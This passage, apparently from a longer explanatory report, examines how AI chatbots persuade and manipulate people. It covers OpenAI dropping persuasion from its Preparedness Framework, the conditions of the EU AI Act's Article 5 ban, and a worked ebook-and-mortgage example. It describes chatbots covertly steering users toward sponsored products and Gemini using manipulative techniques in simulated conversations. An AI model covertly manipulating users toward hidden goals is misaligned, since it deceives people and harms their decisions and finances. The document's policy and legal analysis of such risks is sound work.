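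OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Google's framework, in April 2025. It had originally tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and had rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI said that the framework should cover only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy, and that persuasion didn't fit. It would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, told Fortune that this ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian countries.

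OpenAI's case is stronger on some of these criteria than on others. Severe harm in its framework means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no experiment suggests that chatbot persuasion has come close to that. Most of the effect of one conversation also fades within months. But persuasion is clearly measurable, and some of its effects are impossible to remedy, since an election result stands even if voters later change their minds back. Investigating misuse after release also works badly if the victims don't know they were manipulated.

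According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, documents from Anthropic and Meta also mention manipulation or related risks. But developers have no settled standard for testing for manipulation, so readers can't easily compare one company's reassurances with another's.

### What European law prohibits

The best-known legal safeguard is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. A company must sell or use an AI system that deploys "subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

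According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a technique materially distorts people's behavior only if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The company doesn't have to intend harm. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that harm can accumulate over time, which could matter for companion apps.

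The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines narrow the ban further. The ban does not cover an AI that appeals to emotion if the AI is open about what it is doing and gives accurate information. It also does not cover an AI that misleads people by mistake, provided the company has told them this can happen. The false claims about the airport would therefore probably be legal if they were unintentional.

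The ban is otherwise broad. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* say it covers general-purpose chatbots and free open-source systems. Companies that provide chatbots must build in reasonable safeguards against manipulation, and companies that use them must not bypass those safeguards.

### A shopping assistant under Article 5

The ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues is a good test case. One of their chatbots steered readers towards sponsored books and hid that it was doing so. Suppose one European company used this chatbot to sell ebooks and another used a similar one to sell mortgages.

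| Condition | Ebooks | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| A company uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably | Probably |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Arguably | Arguably |
| Significant harm | No | Likely, if the loan is much worse |

The evidence of distortion is fairly strong. With the covert chatbot, 40.7% of readers chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when a chatbot merely listed those books first. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about

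(40.7 − 26.8) / 40.7 ≈ 34%

of those who chose a sponsored book would have chosen something else without the persuasion. The ebook company could reply that customers were free to read the descriptions and make up their own minds.

It wouldn't need that argument, because a slightly less suitable novel isn't a significant harm. Even a million such customers might not change this, since the Commission's guidelines take scale into account but still expect the effect on each individual to be significant. The mortgage company has a weaker case, because on a loan of €200,000, an interest rate half a percentage point higher costs the customer about €1,000 in the first year alone.

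The ebook company could still be breaking an older consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a regulator needs to show only that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision. For everyday shopping, this law is much more useful than the AI Act's ban.

A company worried about either law would probably add "Sponsored" labels, because openness counts in its favour. But labels made little difference to readers' choices in the experiment, so adding them might make the company's steering easier to defend in court without making it much less effective.

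### Enforcement and the code of practice

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the ban, on their own initiative or after a complaint. But complaints are a poor way to discover covert manipulation, because people rarely notice it.

The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5 and that responsibility was split among many national bodies. The European Commission says that its guidelines on the ban are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the ban means.

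The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Signatories must assess their most advanced models for four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has signed the code, so it has agreed to assess harmful manipulation, which its own framework no longer tracks. The code can apply before anyone has been harmed, whereas a case under Article 5 needs evidence about a particular system and the harm it is likely to do.

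### The cost of removing the skill

Teachers, doctors and therapists also change what people believe and do. A doctor who wants a frightened patient to accept an operation must find out what the patient fears, choose the facts that address it, and earn enough trust for the patient to listen. A fraudster selling a fake cure uses the same skills. An AI without them would be safer, but it would also be much worse at a doctor's work.

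Warnings could have a similar drawback. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 out of every 1,000 smokers to quit who otherwise wouldn't have. If a warning halved that effect, as it did in politics, 30 of those 60 would go on smoking. Nobody knows whether it would, because Orchinik and Rand tested warnings only on political persuasion and left beneficial persuasion for future research. The ideal warning would make people resist bad arguments and still accept good ones, but people are very poor at telling true claims from false ones during a conversation.

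European law deals with this by judging how someone uses the skill. *Recital 29* says that the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as getting the patient's explicit consent. Consent separates a therapist from a fraudster fairly well, because the patient has asked for help changing. Consent is less useful against flattery, since people who enjoy a flattering chatbot come back to it willingly.

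Developers can also leave the skill in place and control the goals it serves. In Google DeepMind's simulated conversations, Gemini rarely used manipulative techniques when its task was only to help someone decide, so preventing concealed goals might stop much of the manipulation while leaving the AI nearly as useful to patients and students. But companies rarely publish the instructions they give their chatbots, and as Salvi and colleagues point out, outsiders can't easily audit a system without access to its objectives and logs.
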